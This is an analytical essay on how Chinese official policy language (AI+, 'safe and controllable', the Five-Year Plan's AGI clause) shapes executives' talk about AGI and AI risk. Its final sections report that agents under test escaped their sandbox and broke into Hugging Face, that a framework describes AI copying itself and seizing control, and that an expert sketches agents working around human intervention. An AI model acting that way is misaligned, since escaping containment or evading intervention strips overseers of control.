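# How Beijing's AI policy language shapes what Chinese executives say about AGI

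## Which official phrases matter, and who writes them?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Several Chinese companies name one or the other as a goal. The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI", which makes some statements ambiguous. China's ruling Communist Party sets the vocabulary of public policy and expects its officials to use it. Instead of AGI or superintelligence, the official vocabulary for AI is mostly about using AI throughout the economy, building it without foreign suppliers, and keeping it safe and under control. How much an official phrase can influence what an executive says depends partly on who issued it and in what kind of text.

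### Who issues the language

The Party stands above the government. Its Central Committee, the smaller Politburo and the general secretary, Xi Jinping, set the overall policy direction. The State Council, China's cabinet, turns that direction into plans, and ministries and agencies write the detailed follow-up documents. The three that matter most for AI are the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which coordinates economic planning; the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology; and the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet.

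The most authoritative texts are those that leaders approve together. In *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, a study for the US research organisation RAND, Wang (2025) includes Party Congress reports, five-year plans and the communiqués of Central Committee meetings in this group, because each results from long bargaining. Drafters of a Party Congress report work through several thousand suggested revisions over about a year.

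A plan from the State Council alone ranks lower, and its force depends partly on its type. China's *Regulations Regarding Official Document Management Work by Party and Government Institutions*, reproduced in Chinese by the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC), list fifteen types of document. An "order" can impose compulsory measures, a "decision" settles an important matter and assigns the work, and "opinions" (意见) set out views on an important problem and ways of handling it. The AI+ plan of August 2025, the central text on spreading AI through the economy, is a set of opinions, so it gives a direction and leaves much of the method to others. The same rules help explain why official documents repeat each other's wording so closely. Drafters must keep each new document consistent with the Party's line and with documents already in force, and an office checks this before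 anyone signs.

A speech by Xi has no document number, but it can outweigh a ministry's plan. Wang notes that Party regulations now require checks on whether regulatory and policy documents agree with the Party's authoritative positions, which include the growing body of Xi's speeches. The public rarely gets the speech itself when he gives it, only a summary from Xinhua, the state news agency, or a later version in *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), the Party's theoretical journal.

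*Original Source*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, rates *Qiushi* as highly authoritative and notes that many of the journal's authors are leaders at the provincial and ministerial level or above. The byline still matters, since the *People's Daily*, the Central Committee's newspaper, may announce an article by Xi on its front page. Zhou (2021) reproduces one such notice, placed just under the masthead. Zhou also counts 24 speeches by Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, in *Qiushi* from 2003 to 2012, less than half of Xi's total in eight years. *Qiushi*'s readers are mainly officials, a point The Scholar's Stage's *Xi Jinping Explains His Political Philosophy* makes about one speech to a closed meeting. It adds that the printed version may differ from what Xi said.

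Newspaper commentary varies most in authority. In the *People's Daily*, unsigned editorials rank highest, followed by "commentator" articles, and both carry views that the Central Committee has approved. Below them come pieces under collective pen names, and then articles signed by individuals. Specialists disagree about how authoritative the pen-name pieces are. Wang treats the foreign-affairs columns signed "Zhong Sheng" as authoritative, if often alarmist. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* cites the scholar Michael Swaine, who first called them "quasi-authoritative" and later reclassified them as a prominent kind of non-authoritative source. The *Global Times*, a combative tabloid that foreign reporters like to quote, belongs to the *People's Daily* but runs as a commercial paper and does not represent its parent's views.

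### What a set phrase is

Officials read these texts closely because of their fixed wording. A set phrase (*tifa*, 提法) is a formula that sums up a policy decision. The Party always uses such phrases deliberately, according to *Watchwords* (2012), China Media Project's introduction to the Party's political vocabulary. Wang offers some tests for recognising one: official media repeat it word for word, it traces back to a leader or a leading body, and it appears in Party documents. It often also combines two competing aims, such as development and security. Small changes in wording can matter a great deal. In 2013 the leadership changed its description of the market's role in allocating resources from "fundamental" to "decisive", and Party outlets explained why the new adjective was more accurate.

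Once leaders announce a phrase, officials repeat it to show their support, a practice called *biaotai* (表态), roughly "declaring where one stands". An official who stays silent, or who keeps using a rival phrase, may be resisting the policy. Analysts can therefore learn something from how widely a phrase spreads. Wang warns them against counting words inside a single document, as many did when "security" appeared 91 times in the 2022 Party Congress report, up from 54 in the previous one. Such counts are a poor guide to priorities, and that would be true for AGI too.

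*Biaotai* is a duty of Party members and officials, but companies also repeat the phrases, apparently in some cases to protect themselves. *For Companies in China, Political Loyalty Comes at a Cost* (Azpúrua, 2025) describes a working paper by Jaya Wen of Harvard Business School, who found that corporate language began to move closer to Party rhetoric in 2015, as companies tried to lower their risk of expropriation. The loyal wording brought them mixed results. A study of company charters provides similar but weaker evidence. SCCEI's *CCP Influence over China's Corporate Governance*, a research summary from Stanford, reports that almost 6% of listed private companies adopted some of the Party's model clauses on "Party building" although the policy did not apply to them at the time. Companies were most likely to do this if a director or the chief executive had political connections.

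Companies also repeat official phrases because they attract money, as with "AI+". Jamestown Foundation's *'AI +' Initiatives Multiply After Years of Experimentation* traces the label through almost a decade of use before it became central policy. In 2017, weeks after the State Council published its first national AI plan, a Beijing newspaper predicted a wave of investment in "AI+education". Makers of security equipment took up "AI+security". Shanghai and Beijing put versions of the label into local policy in 2019 and 2020, and the central government adopted it in its annual work report only in 2024. The state took over wording that businesses were already using to sell things. The phrase alone therefore doesn't show whether an executive who uses it today is expressing loyalty or looking for customers and subsidies.

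### Three families of phrases in one text

Most official language about AI belongs to one of three families. The application family includes "AI+" and "new quality productive forces" (新质生产力), a label for growth driven by innovation. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) lists AI, semiconductors, robotics, electric vehicles and green energy among the sectors this label covers. The self-reliance family includes "self-reliance" (自立自强) and "independent and controllable" (自主可控). The safety family consists of "safe and controllable" (安全可控) and its variants.

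All three families appear in the report of a Politburo "collective study session" on 25 April 2025. The Politburo holds these sessions roughly every six weeks, and usually an outside expert lectures before Xi speaks. This was the first on AI since October 2018, and the lecturer was Zheng Nanning, a computer-vision researcher at Xi'an Jiaotong University. An anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, writes that one earlier lecturer spent over three months preparing and that there can be three rehearsals. A session establishes and publicises the leader's view but seldom launches a policy. Ministries may quote it later, as the industry ministry did in 2021 when its guidance on blockchain cited a session from 2019. The contributor guesses that the success of the AI company DeepSeek in early 2025 prompted the AI session, which would fit the usual preparation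 time.

The official summary, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), uses two of the phrase families in its headline, which calls for China to be self-reliant and "strongly oriented toward applications". The 2018 summary already included orientation toward "needs" and "problems", as ChinaTalk points out, but deep in the text. In 2025 the idea moved up to the headline and the opening paragraph. Further down, Xi calls for AI to merge with industry and upgrade traditional sectors. The summary uses neither "AI+" nor "new quality productive forces", so a family can be present without its best-known slogans.

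On self-reliance, Xi tells the country to master high-end chips and basic software and to build an "independent and controllable" system of AI hardware and software. In the Chinese version posted by Zhejiang province's Department of Transport (*习近平在中共中央政治局第二十次集体学习时强调*), he also concedes that China still has weak points in basic theory and key core technologies. That sentence is missing from the English translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Near the end, Xi turns to safety, speaking of unprecedented risks and asking for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable".

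### Two meanings of "controllable"

The word 可控 ("controllable") appears twice in the April summary, with a different meaning each time. In the phrase 自主可控, it means that China has chips and basic software that no foreign government can cut off. CSET translates this phrase as "autonomously controllable", which an English reader could easily mistake for a reference to autonomous AI.

"Safe, reliable and controllable" describes AI that people can control, without specifying which people. The phrase follows a list of laws, monitoring and emergency systems, so readers can take it to mean that the state should keep control of the technology and its uses. They can equally apply it to the worry, common among AI safety researchers, that a very capable system might escape human control altogether. The word 安全 adds to the ambiguity because it means protection from both accidents and deliberate harm.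 CSET translates one phrase in the AI+ plan as "security and controllability", while Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, translates it as "safe controllability".

A model can meet one standard of control without meeting the other. A model trained entirely on Chinese chips would count as independent and controllable even if nobody could predict its behaviour, while a closely supervised model running on American chips from Nvidia would meet the safety standard but not the supply one. So when an executive promises "controllable" AI, readers need the context to tell which kind the executive means.

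### The AI+ plan

Four months after the study session, the State Council (2025) finished its *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, dated 21 August and made public five days later. The name recalls "Internet Plus", a 2015 policy for moving businesses online in which AI was only the eleventh sub-item. The new plan asks for AI in six fields:

| Field | Examples of what the plan asks for |
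|---|---|
| Science and technology | Large scientific models; faster routes from discovery to product; new methods in philosophy and the social sciences |
| Industrial development | Companies built around AI from the start; AI in factories, farming and services |
| Consumption | AI assistants and companions; connected cars, AI phones, household robots |
| People's livelihoods | AI tutors and health assistants; retraining, and help with the effects on jobs |
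| Governance | AI in city management, government services, public security and environmental monitoring |
| Global cooperation | Open-source technology; help for poorer countries; AI governance through the United Nations |

Eight more headings cover what the six fields need: better models, data, computing power, conditions for building applications, open-source software, skilled people, law and funding, and security.

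The plan calls for the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. By 2035 China should have fully entered the stage of an "intelligent economy" and "intelligent society". The plan does not specify whether the percentages refer to people, households or firms. Geopolitechs reads the 2027 figure as over 70% of people in China, and compares the pace with the spread of mobile payments between 2015 and 2018. On any reading, the percentages measure how widely people use AI and do not set a level of ability for it to reach.

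The State Council addressed the plan to provincial governments and its own ministries, with the NDRC as coordinator. By early September 2025, the National Energy Administration and the NDRC had already issued an "AI+energy" document with a goal of world-leading technology by 2030. The plan is not addressed to companies, but it encourages them to build AI into their strategies and offers support through state funding and procurement. The closest it comes to directing public speech is its closing paragraph, which tells officials to strengthen "propaganda and guidance" and build a broad social consensus behind the initiative.

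Yu sums up the division of labour with an official slogan: the government builds the stage, and enterprises put on the show. These are the companies and speakers whose statements recur:

- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, develops the Qwen models and its own AI chips. Eddie Wu became its chief executive in 2023.
- DeepSeek, which Liang Wenfeng founded, grew out of a hedge fund and became famous in January 2025 for a cheap, openly released reasoning model.
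- Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, came out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. Its main voices are Tang Jie, a founder and scientist, and Zhang Peng, its chief executive.
- Moonshot, the start-up behind the Kimi chatbot, has Yang Zhilin as its founder.
- MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up that Yan Junjie co-founded, makes text, speech and video models.
- Tencent, the owner of WeChat, develops the Hunyuan models. Pony Ma is its best-known founder.
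- Baidu, the search company that Robin Li co-founded, makes the Ernie models.
- Huawei, Ren Zhengfei's telecoms company, makes the Ascend chips, China's leading substitute for Nvidia's. Procurement rules and informal guidance to state-linked data centres give Ascend and other domestic chips a protected market, according to Yu.

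## Do Beijing's plans mention AGI or superintelligence?

China's national plans rarely use 通用人工智能, the Chinese term for AGI. It appears once in the State Council's 2017 AI plan, not at all in the AI+ plan of August 2025, and once in the 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026, which covers the years to 2030. None of these plans makes superintelligence a goal, though officials have used the word in warnings elsewhere.

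Between 2017 and 2026, the term 通用人工智能 spread mostly through local government. "Beijing" can mean the national leadership or the city. The distinction matters because the city had a policy on 通用人工智能 almost three years before national planners put the term into a five-year plan.

### From a research topic to a clause in the Five-Year Plan

The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) aimed to make China a major world centre of AI innovation by 2030. It mentions AGI (通用人工智能) in a box of research topics, where the last topic listed under "big data intelligence" is mathematical models and theory for data-driven AGI. The plan sets no date for this work and assigns it to nobody. Its numerical targets are for industry, including a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan by 2030.

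Some of the plan's most ambitious passages don't use the term 通用人工智能 (artificial general intelligence), so searching only for that term will miss them. Under the plan, researchers should develop "hybrid enhanced intelligence", which combines people and machines, until its learning and thinking approach or exceed the human level. They should also develop perception beyond human ability and AI that generalises well. However, hybrid enhanced intelligence involves people and machines working together, which is different from a machine that matches people on its own.

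The Politburo, whose statements carry the highest authority, took up the term in late April 2023, about five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In one sentence with almost no detail, the readout of its meeting said that China should attach importance to developing 通用人工智能, create an environment for innovation, and attach importance to preventing risks. In *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Heide notes that no earlier Politburo readout had promoted such systems.

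Within weeks, Beijing's city government filled in the detail with a set of measures to promote 通用人工智能 and a "partnership plan" for the industry. Most of the support was for teams training large models, the kind of system behind chatbots. The city planned to pool and subsidise computing power from Alibaba's cloud business and the Beijing Supercomputing Cloud Center. It also wanted capacity from neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei to meet a need that one of the documents called "urgent". A "data partnership" with nine initial members would supply training data. For the longer term, the measures called for "exploring new paths" to 通用人工智能 through embodied systems, such as robots, and systems modelled on the brain, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025).

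Other local governments followed. In December 2023 a contest in Inner Mongolia drew more than 120 companies. Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for 通用人工智能 and co-hosted a national contest with over 300 teams. Winners who set up locally could receive large provincial subsidies. The organisers called both contests "innovation application" competitions, so they were looking for uses even under the 通用人工智能 label. Shanghai opened a programme in April 2025 and divided the subject into embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence.

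Four months later, the AI+ plan left the term out. It would have fit naturally under the heading on improving models, where the State Council asks for basic theory, new model architectures and "multi-path technology exploration". Another heading encourages young researchers to explore AI's "uncharted territories". A laboratory working on AGI could apply for support under either heading, but it would have to describe its work in other words.

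The term returned in March 2026, in Chapter 12 of the 15th Five-Year Plan. Part of one sentence in the section on models and algorithms reads 探索通用人工智能发展路径, "explore development paths for" AGI or general-purpose AI. The section repeats some lines of the AI+ plan word for word, including one on more efficient training and one on evaluating what models can do, but the AGI clause is new. The AI+ plan, issued in August 2025, supported exploring many technical paths without specifying a goal.

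A second passage has attracted less attention. In a box of frontier science projects, the entry on brain research ends with an instruction to build a "brain-inspired general intelligence system" (类脑通用智能系统). A search for the usual term misses this phrase because it lacks the two characters for "artificial". The instruction is also to "build" the system, whereas the better-known clause uses "explore". The entry on AI in the same box covers chips, software, model architecture, explainable algorithms and safety, but contains neither this phrase nor the usual term.

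The premier's annual work report, released at the same meetings, did not mention AGI. Johanna Costigan, an independent writer, points this out in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a Stanford University project's collection of expert comments on the plan. In her view, AGI is important enough for a five-year plan but not pressing enough for a one-year plan.

### Counting the words

These figures are hand counts of the Chinese texts, so the larger ones are approximate.

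| Text | 通用人工智能 (AGI or general-purpose AI) | 超级智能 or 超级人工智能 (superintelligence) | 应用 (application) | 自主 (independent, autonomous) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 AI plan | 1 | 1, in the name of a computing facility | about 90 | about 39 |
| AI+ plan, August 2025 | 0 | 0 | about 35 | 1 |
| 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 (chapters 1–51 of 62) | 1 | 0 | about 80 | about 21 |
| Part Four of the same plan, on AI and digital technology | 1 | 0 | about 23 | 1 |

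The counts for the Five-Year Plan exclude its last chapters, which deal mainly with economic and public security, defence, law, and Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. The table covers only national plans, so it omits the April 2023 readout, the two Beijing city documents and the other local programmes. A table of municipal documents from 2023 would look very different.

Wang's warning against judging priorities by counting words in a document also applies here. Chinese officials use the word "application" about almost everything, and the Five-Year Plan also covers farming, pensions and sport. The comparison is fairest in Part Four, which is about digital technology throughout. That part uses "application" about 23 times and the term for AGI once.

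How often a plan uses 自主 doesn't reliably show how much it is about self-reliance, because the word has several meanings. In the 2017 plan it nearly always describes machines that act on their own, such as drones and driverless vehicles. Its only appearance in the AI+ plan refers to students directing their own study, even though that plan also supports work on Chinese AI chips. In the Five-Year Plan it sometimes means national independence, as in a call for an "independent and controllable" ecosystem of hardware and software, but it also describes the freedom of provinces to allocate land and of cities to manage their housing markets.

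Even counts of the references to AI differ. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, another contributor to DigiChina's collection, finds 52 in the new Five-Year Plan and six in the 2021 plan. The newsletter AI Safety in China counts 30 in the new one. Counting headings and repeated uses in the Chinese text gives a total much closer to Chorzempa's. By that count, about one in fifty references to AI is to 通用人工智能.

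The zeros are the most useful part of the table because they hold whichever method is used. The AI+ plan does not name AGI, and none of the plans makes superintelligence an aim. The one apparent match, in 2017, is a "super intelligent computing" facility, meaning a powerful computer centre.

### AGI or general-purpose AI?

The Chinese term combines 通用, "for general use", and 人工智能, "artificial intelligence". Heide says translators render it, depending on context, as "artificial general intelligence", "general artificial intelligence" or "general-purpose artificial intelligence". English readers tend to take the first to mean machines that equal people, while the third could describe a chatbot that helps with both homework and tax returns.

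Specialists interpret the March 2026 clause differently. Costigan takes "general" to refer to how people can use the tool, whereas American definitions of AGI usually stress human-like intelligence. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute, writing in the same collection, takes the clause to mean artificial general intelligence. So does Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026). AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) also uses "AGI", but warns that the Chinese term does not necessarily have the same connotations.

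The Five-Year Plan contains evidence for both readings. The sentence right after the clause calls for 通用 large models to develop alongside models for particular industries. There 通用 can only mean "general-purpose", and it would be natural for the drafters to use the word in the same sense twice in a row. But the phrase "explore paths" supports the other reading. Chinese companies already sell general-purpose models, which the plan treats as products to promote, so it makes little sense to "explore paths" to them.

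Heide found that in 2023 the *Economic Daily*, a state newspaper that explains the Party's economic policy, took up the Politburo's sentence and described 通用人工智能 as a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". This definition describes more than a versatile tool but does not require it to match human abilities. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence comes closer to a human standard, because its task is to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of people. The city founded the institute in 2020 with support from two national ministries.

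The 2026 clause probably refers to a future technology more capable and more general than present models, without specifying how capable. On that reading, "AGI" is a fair translation as long as readers don't take it as a commitment to build AI that matches or surpasses people.

The vagueness is convenient for both companies and officials. A planner can use 通用人工智能 to mean technology that works in factories, hospitals and government offices without a separate system for each, which fits the AI+ plan very well, while a founder can use it to mean a machine as able as a person. They can sign the same funding application or sit on the same panel without having to correct each other. The city's 2023 measures did roughly this, combining subsidised computing for current large models and a passage on new paths for future systems under one title.

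An executive who wants to be unambiguous can say "ASI" or 超级智能 (superintelligence), which can't be taken to mean a general-purpose tool. In September 2025 remarks quoted by Jamestown, Alibaba's Eddie Wu used the English letters "AGI" and "ASI" in a Chinese sentence.

### Is AGI central to the strategy?

Analysts were already arguing about the state's aims before the Five-Year Plan appeared. The October 2025 article in the Jamestown Foundation's *China Brief* presents AGI as a top priority of the Party's technology planning. It describes a strategy in which breakthroughs in general models would give China control over the most advanced AI, and wide use of AI would bring economic returns and political legitimacy. On this view, the plans' language about applications is compatible with the pursuit of AGI, because the state wants both and expects each to help the other.

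The table shows that the article misreads the national texts. The article treats the 2017 plan as having defined new-generation AI to include 通用人工智能, but the term is only the last item in a list of research topics. A few paragraphs later, the article itself says that policy in 2017 and 2018 "stopped short" of using the term by name. Its account of the AI+ plan is even less accurate. It says the plan urges companies to build businesses with "operating logics rooted in general intelligence", but the Chinese text refers only to 人工智能 (AI), without the word "general". The plan's targets measure how widely people use AI.

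Much of the dispute over strategy is also a dispute over translation. For example, officials at an industry ministry meeting in June 2025 discussed "general large models" and "industry-specific large models", a contrast that later appeared in the Five-Year Plan. Jamestown concludes from this that AGI had become part of national industrial strategy. But if 通用, the word translated as "general", means "general-purpose", as the contrast strongly suggests, the officials were talking about ordinary large models and the conclusion doesn't follow.

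Jamestown's case is stronger where it doesn't depend on the plans' vocabulary. Public money has supported an institute with AGI in its name since 2020, and several provinces and cities have run programmes under the term. In 2018 Xi urged scientists to enter the unexplored territory of AI research and make disruptive breakthroughs. The plans also call for chips, data centres, better algorithms and trained researchers, all of which are necessary for AGI whatever name the government gives its goal. Counting words in the plans can't refute this argument. But a government that only wanted better industrial software could make the same investments, so they don't establish that AGI is the aim.

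Jamestown also expected more prescriptive targets "in the short run" for computing power, model ability and the use of agents. Part Four of the Five-Year Plan sets no numerical target for any of these. It includes instructions for officials to study the case for building very large computing clusters and to set up a system for evaluating models.

The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* made the opposing case in September 2025, a month before Jamestown made its case. It calls the story of a US–China race to AGI powerful but misleading, and contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. Kyle Chan, a researcher on Chinese industrial policy, also argues that Beijing is not racing to AGI.

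The table fits this view much better. In September 2025 the newest national AI plan did not contain the term, and the only earlier State Council plan in the table listed it among research topics. A government in a hurry to reach AGI would presumably have set a date or a measure of progress, and none of the three plans does. Still, the "not racing" argument can be overstated. Governments may pursue things they prefer not to announce, and a plan for spreading AI through the economy is not the first place to look for research goals. The argument also concerns only the state. Counting words in official documents cannot settle whether Chinese companies are trying to build AGI or whether they believe they can.

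Chorzempa, however, points out that China's plan and the American government's AI Action Plan are more alike than the usual contrast suggests, since both treat AI as vital to strategic competition and aim to speed up its development and use. The Five-Year Plan does contain the language of a contest, but the contest it describes is over using AI. Its chapter on AI+ calls on China to seize the "commanding heights" (制高点) of AI's application in industry.

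### What the Five-Year Plan clause changes

Until March 2026, China's main national plans for AI did not set AGI as a goal. A sentence in the 2023 readout was an exception, but the readout summarized a meeting and was not a plan. Whether the statement is true now depends on the plan. It is still true of the AI+ plan, but true only in a weak sense of the Five-Year Plan, which calls for exploring the way to 通用人工智能 but not for achieving it.

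The clause is new in that a document as high-ranking as a five-year plan treats AGI as something for the country to work towards, but observers have been a little too quick to call it a first. Trivium describes the Five-Year Plan as the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI, which is true only if the State Council's 2017 plan was not consequential or its research topic was not AGI. AI Safety in China is more careful and calls the clause the first mention in a major national document since the Politburo's in 2023.

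The clause has some force because it is in a five-year plan. These plans affect budgets, regulatory agendas and officials' incentives, and the preamble of this one states that it should also "guide and regulate" (引导规范) the conduct of actors in society, which would include companies. A local official who wants to fund an AGI laboratory can now cite the national plan, as can a founder applying for the money. The wording is close to that of the Beijing city measures of 2023, which also mentioned exploring paths. Like "AI+", this language was used locally for years before central planners adopted it.

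The plan's verb, 探索 ("explore"), is one Chinese planners use for things they are willing to try without promising a result. In the same plan, they also use it for spring and autumn school holidays and a longer period of compulsory education. AI Safety in China reads the phrase as deliberately cautious, implying neither a near date nor confidence in any one technical route. The plan's table of main indicators also suggests low expectations. Of its 20 entries, the closest to AI is the share of GDP from core digital industries, which is meant to rise from 10.5% to 12.5% by 2030.

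Costigan thinks Chinese companies and investors learn from signals like this that they may discuss AGI, as DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng has done, but that chasing it should not become the country's only approach to AI. This is a reasonable inference from the text, but the clause can only have affected what executives have said since it appeared in March 2026. Wu spoke of AGI and ASI six months earlier, even though the most recent national plan at the time, the AI+ plan, used neither term.

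Executives who name AGI as a goal can now quote a line from the Five-Year Plan in support, but there is still no comparable line about superintelligence in any of the three plans.

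## How do officials talk about AI's dangers?

Chinese officials' warnings about AI became much blunter during 2026. In January the *People's Daily* printed a conversation in which an academic warned about the dangers of superintelligence. By November *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, was telling officials that AI might one day threaten human survival. Between those two publications, Beijing rejected American calls to slow the technology. Officials can hold both positions because the dangers they have in mind include falling behind as well as losing control of AI.

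### What "safe and controllable" covers

In practice, "safe and controllable" (安全可控) covers threats to the Party's political position, social disorder, hostile or criminal use of AI, and AI that stops following human instructions. The word 安全 covers so much partly because it also appears in the term for national security. A *People's Daily* theory article from June 2026 calls AI a key variable in national security and quotes Xi on assessing AI's risks in order to protect the people's interests and the nation.

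Chen Yixin heads the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. His essay of 13 September 2026 in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine of the Cyberspace Administration, is one of the most detailed official accounts of AI's dangers. In the passages that the financial site JRJ (2026) reposted, Chen lists six risks and puts political security first. He writes that more than 500 million people in China were using AI products by June 2026. He says "hostile forces" can use deepfakes, generated articles and automated accounts to produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk, and he treats this as a direct threat to the political system and its ideology.

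Most of the other risks Chen lists are also things people do with AI. He names two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a new stage in which attackers find software flaws in bulk and AI is used to fight AI. He says foreign spies use AI to collect secrets, and that some Chinese users make this easier by putting sensitive material into foreign AI products. His example for war is the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran. He comes closest to describing a failure of the technology itself under the heading of social governance, where he mentions opaque algorithms, poisoned data and automated decisions for which nobody is clearly responsible. None of his six headings is about AI escaping human control.

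A security minister naturally writes about enemies, so the list doesn't cover everything the leadership fears. Officials weren't working from one standard list either. On 1 September the Cyberspace Administration named five kinds of AI security risk (China News Service, 2026). Still, Chen's essay shows which dangers a senior official raises first. Foreign reporters noticed this too, as in Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). Chen wants the state to quickly set up a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). Caixin (2026), a Chinese news magazine, connects the essay to the Five-Year Plan's programme for modernising national security.

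Loss of human control gets more attention in technical guidance. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published on 15 September 2025, is voluntary guidance written by state technical bodies, research institutes and companies under the Cyberspace Administration's direction. It divides risks into those in the technology itself, those from its use, and wider effects on society. This version adds the principle of "trustworthy application, preventing loss of control" (可信应用、防范失控). The first version, from September 2024, had already described a future AI that acquires resources, copies itself and tries to take control from people. Many AI safety researchers would call that a superintelligence scenario, but the framework does not appear to use the word "superintelligence".

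The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which the Chinese government released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, does not seem to either. The plan addresses other countries, and most of its thirteen points are about spreading AI's benefits through infrastructure, open-source technology, common standards and help for poorer states. One point is devoted to safety and covers assessing risks, testing systems and sharing information about threats.

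A third version of the framework may have followed on 14 September 2026. Cowhig's *Preventing AI Doomsday? PRC AI Policy* (2026), a post on a translation blog, includes a ChatGPT answer that mentions this version and describes it as paying special attention to agents and robots.

In a talk on 20 November 2026, Fang Binxing explained what controlling an AI agent would involve. Fang, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, is best known abroad for helping build China's internet censorship system. According to Guangming Online (2026), he sees no evidence that AI is conscious but thinks an agent could be dangerous without being conscious. He argues that an agent that gives its goal more weight than its constraints will treat human intervention as an obstacle and look for ways around it. He puts much of the blame on reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for results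 and can weaken its constraints.

Fang offers four rules for AI. It may make its own plans but not rewrite its final goals. It may improve itself but not approve its own evolution. It may use resources as long as it doesn't create a loop in which it keeps expanding. It may use tools but not widen its own permissions. The phrase "safe and controllable" covers both these rules and Chen's concerns about rumours and spies, though the two have little in common.

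### From the January dialogue to Xi's speeches

The *People's Daily* published its dialogue, *Why the World Is Paying Attention to Superintelligence* (为何全球关注超级人工智能), on 9 January 2026. In it, Peng Fei, a commentator for the paper, spoke to Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who also heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. A month later, China Daily published English excerpts in *Superintelligence development* (2026).

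Zeng sees AGI as still an information-processing tool, but he thinks a superintelligence would develop its own consciousness and often act in ways people could not understand. Even a small mismatch between its goals and human values could be catastrophic. Developers now teach models human preferences mainly through human feedback, but Zeng doubts this would work on a superintelligence. He would rather "slow down a bit" to make AI safe than rush into a situation nobody can reverse.

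The dialogue has little formal authority. Zeng was an academic giving his own opinion, and *China Daily* noted that the views were not necessarily its own. But the Central Committee's newspaper chose the subject and had its own commentator lead the conversation, so editors evidently thought it acceptable to discuss superintelligence as a danger. Zeng's distinction also helps companies because it classes AGI as a useful tool.

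Other Party publications were still playing down the danger. In June the journal *Red Flag Manuscript* (红旗文稿) ran an essay by Yang Jianlei (2026) that describes AI as an extension of human ability, without consciousness or values of its own. Yang lists the panic about machines replacing people as one of several misunderstandings that could lead to strategic misjudgement. The editors presented it as one of three scholars' opinions for readers' reference. Neither Yang nor Zeng was stating policy, and their disagreement suggests that editors had no fixed line in the first half of the year.

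On July 8, Xi himself told the country's scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". In *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026), Trivium interprets this as an escalation from warning about what might go wrong to warning about what is already going wrong. The escalation was fairly small, since Xi had already told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI posed unprecedented risks.

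Nine days later Xi gave the opening speech at the World AI Conference, which he had never attended in person before. In *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (2026), Matt Sheehan, an American specialist on Chinese AI policy, calls the speech Xi's most in-depth discussion of AI to date. The foreign ministry published the text (2026) and not just a summary, so the speech is easier to study than most of what Xi says on AI. One of its four proposals is to strengthen awareness of risk and keep AI safe and controllable.

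Xi repeated most of the safeguards that he had listed to the Politburo in April 2025, such as laws and monitoring. But where Xinhua's summary of that session has "safe, reliable and controllable", he now asked that AI always remain under human control. Chen Zhimin (2026) quotes the passage in the *People's Daily*. This wording removes much of the ambiguity in "controllable", because it points more clearly to machines that obey people than to supervision by the state. China had already used the phrase in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, but Xi's use of it in a major speech led others to repeat it, as both *Qiushi* texts discussed below do.

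Xi's warning was also part of an argument about who should set the rules for AI. In the next sentence, he called on countries to oppose both stretching the concept of national security in AI and putting their own security above that of others, which is China's usual complaint about American export controls. The conference took place as tension with the United States was growing, with both sides taking measures aimed at each other's most advanced models. DigiChina describes the conference as a chance for Beijing to offer the world a different approach to AI development.

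### The Hugging Face break-in

On 24 July, a week after the speech, *Qiushi*'s website published *Who Should Take the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?* (谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？), signed Zhong Yan, which is probably a pen name. The article discussed an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

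The tone is closer to a magazine column than to a policy document. Zhong opens by saying that something people had long feared had finally happened, and compares the agents to an exam candidate who climbs out of the room to search the teacher's drawers for the answers. Zhong then describes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that is told to make paperclips and uses up the Earth to do it. An AI doesn't need bad intentions to cause harm, Zhong explains, because it may take hundreds or thousands of small steps, each harmless, that lead to a result its designers never imagined.

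Zhong also reports that experts disagree. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, puts the chance of a complete loss of control at 10% to 20%, while Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks people are projecting their own behaviour onto machines. Zhong sides with those who are worried, and writes that more and more people see loss of control as a real risk and no longer as science fiction.

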